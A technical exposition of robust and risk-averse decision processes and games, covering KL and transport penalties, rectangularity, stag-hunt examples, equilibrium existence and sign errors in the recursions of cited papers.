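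A graded penalty has a similar effect. With C = (r̃ − r)²/(2κ), the adversary lowers the reward by κ and incurs a penalty of κ/2, so the player values the reward at r − κ/2. If the reward is random and the player doubts its distribution, a KL penalty gives the entropic value again. For example, when the KL term has weight 2, the player values a reward that is 1 or 3 with equal nominal probability at 1.76 instead of 2.

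In each of these cases, the deduction does not depend on V, so the player can calculate it beforehand for every state and action. If the deduction is the same δ everywhere, every value in a discounted process falls by δ/(1 − γ) and the ranking of the actions stays the same. Doubt about rewards can therefore change behaviour only if it is greater for some states or actions than for others.

Iyengar assumes that rewards are known and notes that this loses no generality. In that model, the reward may depend on the next state, so one can split each next state into copies, one for each possible reward. Uncertainty about the reward then becomes uncertainty about which copy comes next. Under a KL penalty, this construction protects only against rewards that have positive nominal probability.

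*Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) and *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) give the adversary a set of rewards as well as a set of transitions for each state and action, and the robust Bellman rule remains a contraction with factor γ. Grand-Clément warns that if the reward depends on the next state and the adversary's choices of rewards and transitions are linked, the expected reward is a product of two quantities that the adversary controls. Even finding the worst case of one fixed policy is then NP-hard, which means no fast general method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

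### Errors that several states share

Rectangularity rules out errors that are correlated across states. Suppose a player passes through two states, A and B, and receives a prize of 1 with probability p after A and with probability 1 − p after B, where p is unknown but lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The expected total is 1 for every p. But a rectangular adversary can set p to 0.2 in A and to 0.8 in B, which makes the worst-case expected total 0.4.

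Iyengar gives an example in which the same thing happens over time. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces in the first round whether it is green, and reveals its colour in the second. The number of blue balls determines the probabilities in both rounds, but a rectangular adversary can assume a different number in each. This allows any probability of red between 1/9 and 1, although the probability is 1/3 for every possible urn.

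Iyengar defends the assumption by arguing that uncertainty in different periods often has independent sources. For example, by the time a driver returns to a junction, traffic conditions may have changed. The assumption fits badly for data packets, which return to the same point in a network much faster than conditions change. Iyengar also proves that, for a stationary policy, an adversary that can choose again on every visit to a state does no more harm than one that must keep its first choice.

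If the unknown model never changes, a player may still do better by learning from experience. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions always leads to a state with reward 1 and the other to a state with reward 0, after which the player returns to the start. The player does not know which action is which. With γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy mixes evenly and guarantees 2.37. A player who mixes evenly the first time, sees the result and then always takes the better action guarantees 4.29. This advantage disappears if the ambiguity set also contains every mixture of the two models, because the adversary can then choose the even mixture, which makes the actions equally good.

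The main reply to these objections is that the problem is intractable in general without rectangularity. Grand-Clément presents a proof by Goh and colleagues based on the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once and return to its start. Each point is a state. The player makes no choices and earns 1 on each visit to the starting point. The adversary chooses the transition probabilities along the links, but the probabilities into each point must sum to one, as those out of it do. The probabilities allowed at one state therefore depend on those chosen at others, so the set of allowed probabilities is not rectangular.

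The adversary wants to delay the player's return as long as possible. With N points, the condition keeps the average return time at or below N, so the player's value cannot fall below 1/(1 − γ^N). The adversary can reach this bound only if a complete tour exists. Any method that finds the worst case would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard.

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the absence of contractive Bellman operators for such sets. Grand-Clément gives a more precise account, in which the rule T still contracts if the set is not rectangular, but its fixed point need not be the worst-case value. T lets the adversary choose separately in each state, so it treats the set as if it were rectangular. Its fixed point is therefore a safe lower bound, but it can be far too low, like the 0.4 above.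 Despite the general hardness result, Grand-Clément describes several special classes of non-rectangular sets that remain tractable under further assumptions.

Errors in rewards are easier to handle than errors in transitions. If the transitions are known, the expected total is linear in the rewards, and Grand-Clément shows that an optimal stationary policy exists even when reward errors are correlated across states. When the possible rewards form a finite list or a polytope, the policy can be found by linear programming. Suppose one of two actions gives a reward of 1 in every round and the other gives 0, and the player does not know which. If the uncertainty set allows each reward to vary separately between 0 and 1, both could be 0, so the player cannot guarantee more than 0. If the set includes only the cases where exactly one action gives 1, choosing each action with equal probability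 guarantees an average of one half per round.

The environment penalty has its own form of rectangularity, because the adversary is penalised separately for each transition it distorts. In the example with A and B, it can still distort p in opposite directions, which makes the player too cautious. The player can also be not cautious enough when a single mistake affects many transitions in the same way. Suppose the player takes the gamble between 5 and 0 ten times, with independent outcomes and no discounting. At β = 0.5, each gamble is worth 2.65 if the adversary is penalised for every distortion. If all ten share one wrong probability and the adversary is penalised only once, each is worth 0.32.

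## Penalising doubt about the opponents' mixed strategies

A hunter who knows the forest and the value of a stag may still misjudge the other hunter. To guard against that mistake, the player can use a divergence penalty whose reference is the opponents' mixed strategies π_-i instead of the nominal transitions. In a one-shot game, player i then values a mixed strategy π_i at

V_i(π_i, π_-i) = inf over p of { π_iᵀ R_i p + (1/τ_i) D(p, π_-i) }

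R_i is player i's payoff table, with a row for each of the player's actions and a column for each combination of the others' actions. π_iᵀ R_i p is therefore player i's expected payoff when the others play according to p. As before, a larger τ_i makes the player more cautious.

With several opponents, p is a distribution over their joint actions, so the adversary can correlate players who actually choose independently. Suppose a hunter needs at least one of two partners, each of whom comes with probability 1/2. If they decide independently, at least one comes with probability 3/4. If they always make the same choice, that probability falls to 1/2, although each partner still comes half the time. With τ = 1, the KL penalty for this distortion is log 2, or about 0.69.

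The other players choose π_-i with π_i in mind, whereas nobody chooses the nominal transition probabilities. Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control*, call uncertainty about π_-i endogenous, because an agent who changes its behaviour also changes the uncertainty it is guarding against. In a robust decision process, the player only has to find the best policy for a fixed reference, but in a game the reference must itself be a best response by players who have doubts of their own. The 0.6 in the stag hunt is therefore only one hunter's provisional estimate, and it may change once the other hunter reacts.

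### One adversary, or one for each action

In the formula above, a single adversary sees the whole mixed strategy π_i and picks one distribution p. Mazumdar and colleagues call this aggregate risk aversion. In their alternative, action-dependent risk aversion, each of the player's own actions a has a separate adversary:

Σ_a π_i(a) · inf over p_a of { R_i(a, ·) p_a + (1/τ_i) D(p_a, π_-i) }

Here R_i(a, ·) is the row of the payoff table for action a. The player computes a risk-adjusted value for each action and averages them. Since an average cannot exceed its largest term, some pure action is always a best choice.

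The stag hunt shows the difference. Take the KL penalty with τ = 1 and a partner who hunts stag with probability 0.6. Under action-dependent risk aversion, stag is worth 0.89 and hare 2, so the hunter picks hare. Under aggregate risk aversion, a hunter who chooses stag with probability x receives on average 2 + 2x if the partner hunts stag and 2 − 2x if the partner hunts hare. By the entropic formula, this strategy is worth

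2 − log( 0.6 · exp(−2x) + 0.4 · exp(2x) ).

The product of the two terms inside the logarithm is 0.24 for every x, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens at x = ¼ log 1.5, or about 0.10, where the value is about 2.02. The aggregate player therefore hunts stag about 10% of the time. This small gamble yields 2.2 or 1.8, and it is worth taking because, as a gamble gets smaller, the penalty's reduction of its value shrinks much faster than the gamble itself. The adversary replies by setting the partner's probability of stag to one half, which makes the hunter indifferent between all strategies.

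For any given strategy, the action-dependent value is never higher than the aggregate one. To prove this, let X_a be the random payoff of action a and let ρ be the convex risk measure that belongs to the penalty. The convexity axiom, applied to several payoffs at once, gives

ρ( Σ_a π_i(a) X_a ) ≤ Σ_a π_i(a) ρ(X_a).

Negating both sides turns the left into the aggregate value and the right into the action-dependent value, so the aggregate value is at least as large. Adversaries who choose separately could all choose the same p, so together they can do at least as much harm as a single adversary. The two values are equal for pure strategies. For the strategy with 10% stag, the aggregate value is 2.02 and the action-dependent value is 1.89.

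Mazumdar and colleagues nevertheless describe the aggregate form as "more conservative". Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2025), in *Tractable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Behavioral Economics*, the conference version of the same work, keep that description but add that the aggregate cost is lower than the action-dependent cost. A lower cost is a higher value, so their inequality agrees with the proof above (except that it should allow equality) and conflicts with their description. How cautiously each player acts is a separate matter, and it depends on τ:

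| τ | Aggregate: probability of stag | Aggregate: value | Action-dependent: choice | Action-dependent: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 2.30 | Stag | 2.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.68 | 2.14 | Stag | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.04 | Hare | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.02 | Hare | 2.00 |

At τ = 0.15, the aggregate player already hedges while the action-dependent player still plays only stag. From about τ = 0.2, the action-dependent player no longer plays stag and is the more cautious of the two.

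The appropriate form depends on what a mixed strategy represents. An aggregate player benefits from hedging only by committing to the coin's result. If the coin comes up stag and the hunter reconsiders, stag is worth 0.89 and hare 2, so the hunter will want to ignore the coin. An action-dependent player never has this problem. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, interprets a mixed strategy as a belief about which pure actions opponents from a large population will play. Formenti's "robust Nash equilibrium" requires every action in use to be optimal under a penalty centred on the opponents' actual play, which is the action-dependent form. Mazumdar and colleagues support the aggregate form by citing work by Oprea and Robalino, which suggests that it may be a better model of human risk aversion.

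Equilibrium among players who distrust their beliefs is an older idea than either form. Formenti traces it to work in the 1990s, including models by Dow and Werlang and by Lo. Dow and Werlang's players hold beliefs that need not add up like probabilities, while Lo's players consider the worst case over a set of beliefs. A graded penalty removes the need to decide exactly which beliefs belong in such a set.

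### Aversion to one's own randomness

In both forms, the adversary can distort only the opponents' strategies. This is reasonable if the penalty represents doubt about a model, because players choose their own mixing probabilities and have no reason to doubt them. A player who dislikes variable payoffs, however, might also object to the variation caused by their own randomisation. In the stag hunt with τ = 1, applying the entropic formula to both hunters' randomness lowers the value of playing stag with probability 10% from 2.02 to 1.81.

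Aversion to one's own randomness can also leave a game without any equilibrium. Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, illustrate this with a game that they credit to Crawford. One version has these payoffs for the row player, and the column player loses whatever the row player gains:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1 | 0 |
| **Down** | 0 | 2 |

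Suppose the column player is risk-neutral and the row player values a gamble at its expected payoff minus its variance. If the column player chooses left with probability 0.42, up and down are each worth about 0.18 to the row player, but an even mixture of them is worth only 0.04 because randomising adds variance. At any other probability, one of the two actions is strictly better, so the row player never randomises. But no pair of pure actions is stable either, because the best reply to up is right, to right is down, to down is left, and to left is up.

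Fiat and Papadimitriou prove that this is typical. Suppose a player's valuation is strictly convex in the player's own probabilities, so that a mixture is worth less than the average of its parts. In almost every game, such a player uses a pure strategy in any equilibrium. If every player has such a valuation, only pure equilibria can exist, and about 37% of large random games have none. Deciding whether a two-player game has an equilibrium is NP-complete for several such valuations, including expectation minus variance.

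Expectation minus variance is not a convex risk measure, because it violates monotonicity. For example, it ranks a sure 0 above an even chance of 0 or 10. But an equilibrium can fail to exist even with a measure that satisfies all three axioms, such as the average of the expected payoff and the Average Value at Risk over the worst half of outcomes. If the row player uses this measure, up and down are equally good when the column player chooses left with probability 0.6, and each is worth 0.4. An even mixture is worth 0.35, so again the row player never mixes and no equilibrium exists.

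The entropic measure is an exception. A player who applies it to all randomness, including their own, ranks strategies by expected exponential utility, which is linear in the player's own probabilities. An equilibrium therefore exists by Nash's theorem applied to the transformed payoffs. Mazumdar and colleagues write that leaving out the player's own randomness "appears to be necessary" for existence. It is necessary for a result that covers every convex risk measure, but not for one limited to the KL penalty.

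### Why an equilibrium exists

If players are averse only to the randomness in other players' strategies, an equilibrium always exists. Mazumdar and colleagues prove this using Rosen's theorem on convex games, and call the equilibrium a risk-averse Nash equilibrium. The theorem requires each player's strategy set to be closed, bounded and convex, and each player's payoff to be continuous in everyone's strategies and concave in the player's own.

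Mixed strategies satisfy the condition on sets. With the opponents' strategies fixed, the expression inside the infimum is linear in π_i for each p, because the penalty does not involve π_i. The aggregate value is an infimum of these linear functions, so it is concave. The action-dependent value is linear in π_i and therefore also concave. If D is continuous, so is the infimum, since p ranges over a closed and bounded set. KL is not continuous, because it jumps to infinity when the reference's probability for an action falls to zero while p's stays positive. But the entropic formula is continuous in both players' strategies, so the theorem covers KL as well.

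Fiat and Papadimitriou give a short proof that concavity is enough for an equilibrium to exist. From any strategy profile, let each player move to the strategy that maximises their value minus the squared distance from their current strategy. The squared distance makes this maximiser unique, and it varies continuously with the profile, so by Brouwer's theorem the rule leaves some profile unchanged. Suppose a player at this profile could gain g > 0 by switching to another strategy at distance d. By concavity, moving a fraction t of the way would gain at least tg, while the deduction would be only t²d². For small t the gain exceeds the deduction, so the player would have moved, which is a contradiction. With a strictly convex valuation, the partial move may gain nothing, so the argument fails.

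The theorem does not establish how many equilibria there are or how to find one, and risk aversion without bounded rationality does not make the search efficient. In the stag hunt, let both hunters have aggregate risk aversion with a KL penalty and τ = 1. There are then three equilibria: both hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 0.98. In the ordinary game, the mixed equilibrium is at 0.50. At 0.98, each hunter acts as if the other hunted stag only half the time, so the strategies of the two imagined adversaries differ from those the hunters actually play.

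The mixed equilibrium also shows how much the hunters must trust each other for both to hunt stag. If each expects the other to hunt stag 97% of the time, the best response is to hunt stag 87% of the time. If both anticipate this, the best response falls to 47%, and after that to hunting only hare. Beliefs above 98% lead to stag instead. With action-dependent risk aversion, the threshold is 88%.

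Hunting stag together remains an equilibrium however cautious the hunters are, because a KL adversary cannot introduce an action to which the reference strategy gives zero probability. In any game, a KL penalty changes nothing when all opponents play pure strategies, so the risk-averse game has exactly the same pure Nash equilibria as the original. This is a serious limitation for a player who worries that others may do something unexpected.

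### Balls around the opponents' strategies

Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, close this gap with an ambiguity set. They measure how far one distribution is from another by the work needed to rearrange it, as if probability were earth to be carted from place to place. Let d(b, b̂) be a distance between two actions of the opponents. The simplest version of the optimal-transport distance between π_-i and σ is

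W(π_-i, σ) = min over γ of Σ_b,b̂ γ(b, b̂) d(b, b̂)

where γ(b, b̂) is the amount of probability moved from b to b̂. The amounts leaving each action must add up to its probability under π_-i, and the amounts arriving must add up to its probability under σ. A profile π is a strategically robust equilibrium with radius ε if every player's strategy π_i maximises

min of π_iᵀ R_i σ over all σ with W(π_-i, σ) ≤ ε.

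The ball is centred on the other players' equilibrium behaviour, so it moves when that behaviour changes. When the radius ε is 0, the ball contains only that behaviour, and the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. When the ball contains every distribution, each player chooses a security strategy, which maximises their worst-case payoff. Lanzetti and colleagues note that the radius has no effect in two-player zero-sum games, where Nash equilibria and security strategies coincide.

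Strategically robust equilibria exist under the same conditions as mixed Nash equilibria, namely finite action sets, or compact ones with continuous payoffs. The proof is a fixed-point argument like the one above, but it must also show that the ball changes continuously as its centre moves.

To compute a best response, Lanzetti and colleagues turn the radius into a price, as a Lagrange multiplier does for a KL ball. The worst payoff over the ball equals

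max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λε + Σ_b π_-i(b) · min over b̂ of [ π_iᵀ R_i(·, b̂) + λ d(b, b̂) ] }.

An adversary may replace each action b that the opponents intend with an action b̂, at a penalty of λ per unit of distance. The player's problem then becomes a linear program, even though the ball contains infinitely many distributions. Using this reformulation, Lanzetti and colleagues prove that computing an approximate strategically robust equilibrium is in PPAD, as is computing an approximate Nash equilibrium. For two players, the linear complementarity solvers that researchers already use for Nash equilibria can find such an equilibrium. The problem is still not easy, because at ε = 0 it is the Nash problem. Lanzetti and colleagues conjecture that more robustness may make it easier, because security strategies require only linear programming.

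The main example is a street crossing, where a car can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and a family can wait or cross. In one Nash equilibrium the car maintains its speed and the family waits, but if the family crosses instead, the payoffs are −50 for the car and −100 for the family. In another the car stops and the family crosses, and there is also a mixed equilibrium. From a radius of just over 0.03, the car decelerates instead of maintaining its speed when the family waits. Between 0.11 and 0.65, the only equilibrium is for the car to decelerate and the family to wait, which is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game. From 0.66, the car stops and the family waits, so neither moves. Even if only 3% of families cross unexpectedly, decelerating gives the car a higher average payoff and less variance than maintaining its speed.

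Robustness can also raise players' payoffs when nobody deviates. Lanzetti and colleagues call this "coordination via robustification" and show it in an inspection game, where an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The first number in each cell is the employee's payoff.

| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Shirk** | 0, −5 | 10, −10 |
| **Work** | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

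At the Nash equilibrium, the employee shirks half the time and the employer inspects half the time. The average payoffs are 5 for the employee and −2.5 for the employer. If both guard against a change of up to ε in the other's probabilities, the employee fears more inspection than expected and will shirk only if the expected inspection rate is at most 0.5 − ε. The employer fears more shirking and will skip inspections only if the expected shirking rate is at most 0.5 − ε. In equilibrium, both rates equal 0.5 − ε. With ε = 0.25, the payoffs rise to about 5.6 for the employee and 0.6 for the employer.

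Lanzetti and colleagues find similar gains in a free-rider problem and in a small traffic network where an extra road slows travel at the Nash equilibrium. These examples don't establish a general result, and in the stag hunt the players can do worse. With a distance of 1 between stag and hare, the mixed equilibrium is at 0.5 + ε. Once ε exceeds 0.5, only the equilibrium in which both hunt hare remains, and each hunter gets 2 instead of a possible 4.

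### What a transport distance captures

Lanzetti and colleagues reject KL balls because they give no protection against actions that have zero probability at the equilibrium. But total variation and reverse KL do not have this weakness, so this is not by itself a reason to prefer transport to every divergence.

A transport distance takes into account how different two actions are, whereas a φ-divergence treats them only as labels. Suppose a partner plans to arrive at six o'clock but could come at seven or eight, and let d be the difference in hours. With ε = 0.1, the adversary can move 10% of the probability to seven or 5% to eight. Total variation treats both delays alike, and KL rules out both. In the street-crossing experiment, Lanzetti and colleagues set every distance between different actions to 1, which makes the transport distance equal to total variation. The experiment therefore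 demonstrates protection against unused actions but not the benefit of a graded distance.

The difference is even larger when actions are continuous, such as prices, quantities or steering angles. The strategies of producing exactly 100 units and exactly 101 units have an infinite KL divergence but a transport distance of 1. If each player's payoff is also concave in their own action, Lanzetti and colleagues show that a strategically robust equilibrium exists in pure strategies and still protects against opponents who randomise. *Strategically Robust Aggregative Games* (2026) applies the method to large populations in which only the total matters, such as the traffic on a road. Each agent puts a single transport ball around the aggregate behaviour and does not need to model any individual.

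The modeller has to choose the distance d, and a wrong choice makes some harmful deviations look remote. KL, by contrast, requires no judgement about which actions resemble each other.

A penalty can also use distances directly, without a ball. Velasevic and colleagues study players who continuously adjust the controls of a shared system. Their adversary replaces the other players' control inputs u with d and incurs a penalty of m‖d − u‖², where m is a weight. A larger m makes the players less cautious, which is the opposite of τ's effect. As m grows without limit, the players return to Nash equilibrium. A player can also set a different weight for each opponent, trusting some more than others. Since these players do not randomise, a KL penalty would leave their behaviour unchanged.

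In one example, two players jointly hold down a quantity that would otherwise grow by 5% at every step. At the Nash equilibrium, it shrinks by only about 2% a step for most of the horizon, because each player relies on the other's effort. If one player does somewhat less than expected, the quantity may stop shrinking or grow, and the error compounds.

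## The game with both penalties

A hunter often has reason to doubt both the partner and the conditions in the forest. These doubts interact because hunting stag succeeds only if the partner joins in and conditions are then favorable. Mazumdar and colleagues combine the opponent penalty and the environment penalty in a single recursion and call the result a risk-averse Markov game.

### From next-state values to a payoff table and back

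As in the ordinary game, the calculation works backwards from the last round H. In round h, player i has a payoff table for each state s. Its entry for the joint action a is

Q_i(s, a, h) = r_i(s, a) + inf over P̃ of { Σ_s′ P̃(s′) V_i(s′, h + 1) + (1/β_i) D_env(P̃, P(· | s, a)) }

This is the environment penalty from the single-agent case, applied to each joint action separately. The opponent penalty then turns the table into a single number:

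V_i(s, h) = inf over p of { π_iᵀ Q_i(s, ·, h) p + (1/τ_i) D_opp(p, π_-i) }

Here π_i and π_-i are the mixed strategies for state s and round h. The players' tables together form a matrix game. An equilibrium of this game gives the strategies for that state and round, which determine V_i(s, h). The calculation then moves back to round h − 1. When the calculation reaches a round, the tables contain only known numbers, so the existence result for one-shot games applies each time.

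In a game with two players who each have two actions, a player imagines one opponent adversary and four environment adversaries in every state and round. The opponent adversary knows only the player's mixed strategy. Each environment adversary acts after the players have chosen their actions, so its distortion can depend on those actions.

If τ_i tends to zero, player i trusts the opponents' mixed strategies and guards only against the environment. If β_i tends to zero, only the opponent penalty remains. If both are zero, the recursion reduces to that of an ordinary Markov game. With a single player, it reduces to that of a soft robust decision process.

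### A hunt with two doubts

Suppose that hunting stag together brings no immediate reward but leads to a state worth 5 with nominal probability 0.8 and to a state worth 0 otherwise. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets 0. Hunting hare brings 2 immediately and nothing later. The partner hunts stag with probability 0.8, both penalties are KL, β is 0.5 and τ is 0.3.

The environment penalty comes first. A joint stag hunt now leads to the same gamble between 5 and 0 as in the single-agent example, where this penalty lowered the value from 4 to 2.65. The hunter's payoff table is therefore

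| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 2.65 | 0 |
| **Hare** | 2 | 2 |

The opponent penalty now applies to each row. Hare is still worth 2, and by the entropic formula stag is worth

−(1/0.3) log( 0.8 · exp(−0.3 × 2.65) + 0.2 ) ≈ 1.93.

The next table compares this result with those for one penalty or none. Its last column gives the probability of the partner hunting stag that makes stag and hare equally good.

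| Penalties | Table entry for joint stag | Value of playing stag | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 3.20 | 0.50 |
| Environment only | 2.65 | 2.12 | 0.75 |
| Opponent only | 4.00 | 2.73 | 0.65 |
| Both | 2.65 | 1.93 | 0.82 |

Stag is better than hare under either penalty alone, but hare is better under both together. To switch to hare, the hunter would need a β of about 0.55 with only the environment penalty, or a τ of about 0.69 with only the opponent penalty.

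Together, the two penalties lower the value of stag by less than the sum of their separate effects. The environment penalty alone lowers it by 1.08 and the opponent penalty alone by 0.47, but both together lower it by 1.27. The environment penalty reduces the value of the joint hunt to 2.65, which makes the partner's choice matter less, so adding the opponent penalty lowers the value of stag by only another 0.19.

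The remaining 1.93 is the expected payoff under the adversaries' choices plus the two penalties. The adversaries lower the partner's probability of hunting stag from 0.8 to 0.64 and the probability of the good state from 0.8 to 0.25, which makes the expected payoff 0.80. The opponent penalty adds 0.22. The environment penalty is 1.415, but the adversary incurs it only if the partner hunts stag, so it adds 0.64 × 1.415, or 0.91.

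These figures compare pure actions. An aggregate player, who faces a single opponent adversary for the whole mixed strategy, can do slightly better by hunting stag about 33% of the time, for a value of 2.02. With only one of the penalties, the same player would always hunt stag.

The partner's 0.8 is assumed and is not an equilibrium strategy. Hunting stag together remains an equilibrium because 2.65 exceeds 2, and the KL opponent penalty cannot remove it at any value of τ. The environment penalty changes the payoff table, so once β exceeds about 0.76, the entry for joint stag falls below 2 and this equilibrium disappears.

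### The sign of V

The recursion above treats V as a payoff throughout. In the 2024 preprint, Mazumdar and colleagues instead define it as a loss,

V_i = sup over p of { −π_iᵀ Q_i p − D_opp(p, π_-i) },

and then insert this loss into the formula for the next table as if it were a payoff:

Q_i = inf over P̃ of { R_i + P̃V_i + D_env(P̃, P) }.

Taken literally, this definition lowers an action's value when it leads to better future states. In the hunt, the state worth 5 would enter as −5, and the table entry for joint stag would be −4.59 instead of 2.65. The hunter would avoid the stag because a possible success would lower the value of hunting it. Even without penalties, a fixed sequence of rewards would have the value −r_1 + r_2 − r_3 + …, so the recursion would not reduce to an ordinary Markov game. Mazumdar and colleagues print the same signs in the 2025 conference version, but state there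 that the definition does reduce to the ordinary case.

The error probably has little effect on their results. Their theorem on computing equilibria holds for any payoff table, regardless of how the entries arise. Agents in the grid-world experiment reach their goals in some settings, which suggests that the code uses the correct signs.

Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, put a minus sign in front of the supremum:

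V_i(s) = −sup over p of { −π_iᵀ Q_i(s, ·) p − D_opp(p, π_-i) }

Q_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a) + γ · inf over P̃ of { P̃V_i + D_env(P̃, P(· | s, a)) }

Since −sup{−x} equals inf{x}, V_i is now a payoff. Apart from the discount factor, this is the recursion given at the start, with 1/τ_i and 1/β_i included in the penalties.

Another solution is to use losses everywhere. Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, define Q_i as −r_i plus the discounted expected loss from the next state, and use −Q_i as the payoff table. They leave out the environment penalty, although they expect most of their results to carry over to the version that includes it. To restore it in this convention, one would have to replace the infimum with a supremum:

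Q_i(s, a) = −r_i(s, a) + γ · sup over P̃ of { P̃V_i − (1/β_i) D_env(P̃, P(· | s, a)) }

The same mixture of signs appears in the general recursion of Gonzales and colleagues, but their formula for the entropic case treats V as a payoff. Adding 1 to every reward in the last round reveals the error in any version that uses payoffs, because without discounting every earlier value must rise by 1.

### Two penalties or one risk measure

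An earlier model covers both sources of risk with a single measure. Huang, Pham and Haskell (2019), in *Model and Reinforcement Learning for Markov Games with Risk Preferences*, consider the random cost

c_i(s, A) + γ v_i(S′),

where A is the joint action, S′ is the next state and v_i is the risk-adjusted cost from there on. They apply one risk measure to the joint distribution of A and S′. A player in this model has a single attitude to both kinds of risk. The joint distribution also includes the player's own random choice, so the player is averse to that as well.

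Huang and colleagues state that their game always has an equilibrium in stationary strategies. Their proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires each player's best responses to form a convex set. This condition fails in the two-by-two game discussed earlier, where the row player averages the expected payoff and the Average Value at Risk. Against one of the column player's strategies, up and down are both best responses, but no mixture of them is. The game has no equilibrium, yet it appears to satisfy their assumptions as a Markov game with a single state, so their theorem seems to need a further condition.

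With KL penalties and τ = β, the two-penalty recursion also reduces to a single measure, provided the player uses a pure action. If the immediate reward is zero, the environment step makes exp(−τQ) the average of exp(−τV) over next states. The opponent step then averages exp(−τQ) over the opponents' actions. The result is −(1/τ) log E[exp(−τV)], where the expectation is over both the opponents' actions and the next states. In the hunt, choosing stag leads to the good state with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and stag is worth 2.29 if τ = β = 0.3 and 1.77 if τ = β = 0.5.

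When β and τ differ, the source of the risk matters. Stag is worth 1.93 when β is 0.5 and τ is 0.3, but 2.05 when the two values are exchanged. A hunter with the first setting takes the hare and a hunter with the second goes for the stag, although both face the same gamble of 5 with probability 0.64 and 0 otherwise. No measure based only on the distribution of the final payoff can therefore describe both hunters. Caution about the environment lowers the value of stag more in this example because the environment penalty applies to a difference of 5 between the next states, while the opponent penalty applies to the smaller difference that remains.

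Separate parameters are useful because opponents' strategies change over time, as Gonzales and colleagues stress, while the environment's dynamics stay fixed. Records of past transitions therefore remain informative, so a hunter who has known the forest for years can choose a small β, but may need a large τ for a new partner or an old one who is still learning.

### Risk in each round and risk in the total

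Substituting the formulas for Q and V into each other, round after round, gives the value at the start as

V_i = inf of E[ Σ_h ( r_i + (1/τ_i) D_opp(p_h, π_-i) + (1/β_i) D_env(P̃_h, P) ) ]

The infimum is over all the adversaries' choices, and the expectation is over the resulting path of play. Zhang and Mazumdar (2026) write the objective in this form, with discounting and only the opponent penalty. The adversaries incur a new penalty in every round in which they distort the opponents' strategies or the dynamics, and their distortions accumulate along the path.

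This accumulation can make a player much more cautious than one would expect from any single round. Suppose a player receives 1 or 0 on a fair coin toss in each of ten rounds, and measures risk by the average over the worst half of outcomes. This measure gives 3.77 when applied to the total, whose expected value is 5, but 0 when applied round by round, because the worst half of each toss is always 0. The adversary in each round can at most double the probability of an outcome, but ten successive adversaries can multiply the probability of a path by 1,024. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) describes such nested measures as "typically hard to interpret".

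With the KL penalty and τ = 1, the ten tosses are worth 3.80 in both calculations. This agreement is unusual, as Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) explain in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, because nested measures generally depend on when the player learns the outcome. The worst-half measure, for example, gives 3.77 if all ten tosses are revealed together and 0 if they are revealed one at a time, although the total has the same distribution. Kupper and Schachermayer proved that only measures of the entropic type, including the ordinary expectation, can be nested and still depend only on the distribution of the total. Their theorem assumes that every possible loss carries some risk, and Beiglböck and colleagues prove that it holds even with only two periods.

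Games with both penalties usually fall outside this exception even if both are KL, because β and τ differ. Discounting also makes the parameters differ, this time between rounds. Multiplying an entropic value with parameter β by γ gives the entropic value of the discounted payoff with parameter β/γ. In today's units, caution about a transition whose outcome arrives k rounds from now therefore has parameter β/γ^k, which is almost three times β when γ = 0.9 and k = 10. So a discounted game does not give the entropic value of the discounted total, even if β and τ are equal.

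Errors in the values, by contrast, only add up, because changing payoffs by at most c changes a risk-adjusted value by at most c. If the strategies stay the same and each of the H rounds of the calculation adds an error of at most e, the value at the first stage is wrong by at most H × e.

### Plans that stay optimal

A player could avoid this accumulation by applying a risk measure directly to the total reward. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011) describes a version of this approach as common among practitioners, who reassess the risk of all remaining costs at each date. But a plan that looks best at the start may look wrong later, even if nothing unexpected has happened.

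For example, suppose a hunter has an even chance of a windfall of 10, in which case there is no need to hunt. Otherwise the hunter chooses between a hare worth 2 and a stag worth 4 that is caught with probability 0.6. The hunter values a plan by its average total payoff over the worst half of outcomes. Before the hunter learns about the windfall, this worst half consists of the cases without one. Hunting the stag averages 2.4 in those cases and hunting the hare averages 2, so the hunter plans to hunt the stag. If the windfall does not come, the hunter applies the same measure to the hunt alone. The worst half of the stag hunt's outcomes averages only 0.8, so the hunter takes the hare instead.

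This plan is not time consistent in the sense of *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026), because it is optimal at the start but not at every later stage, given what has happened by then. The nested calculation evaluates the hunt first, where hare is better, and then uses the resulting value of 2 to evaluate the windfall. The resulting plan is time consistent and never includes the stag, but by the hunter's original measure of the total, it is worth 2 instead of 2.4.

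Nesting also makes the backward calculation possible. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) points out that a risk measure applied to the total generally has no dynamic programming equation. Shapiro and Li add that, among coherent measures that depend only on the distribution, only the expectation and the worst case can be both applied to the total and written in nested form. The entropic measure is not coherent, so this restriction does not apply to it. But according to *Dynamic risk measures* (2010), a player who applies it to the total must keep the same parameter at every date for the assessments to be consistent.

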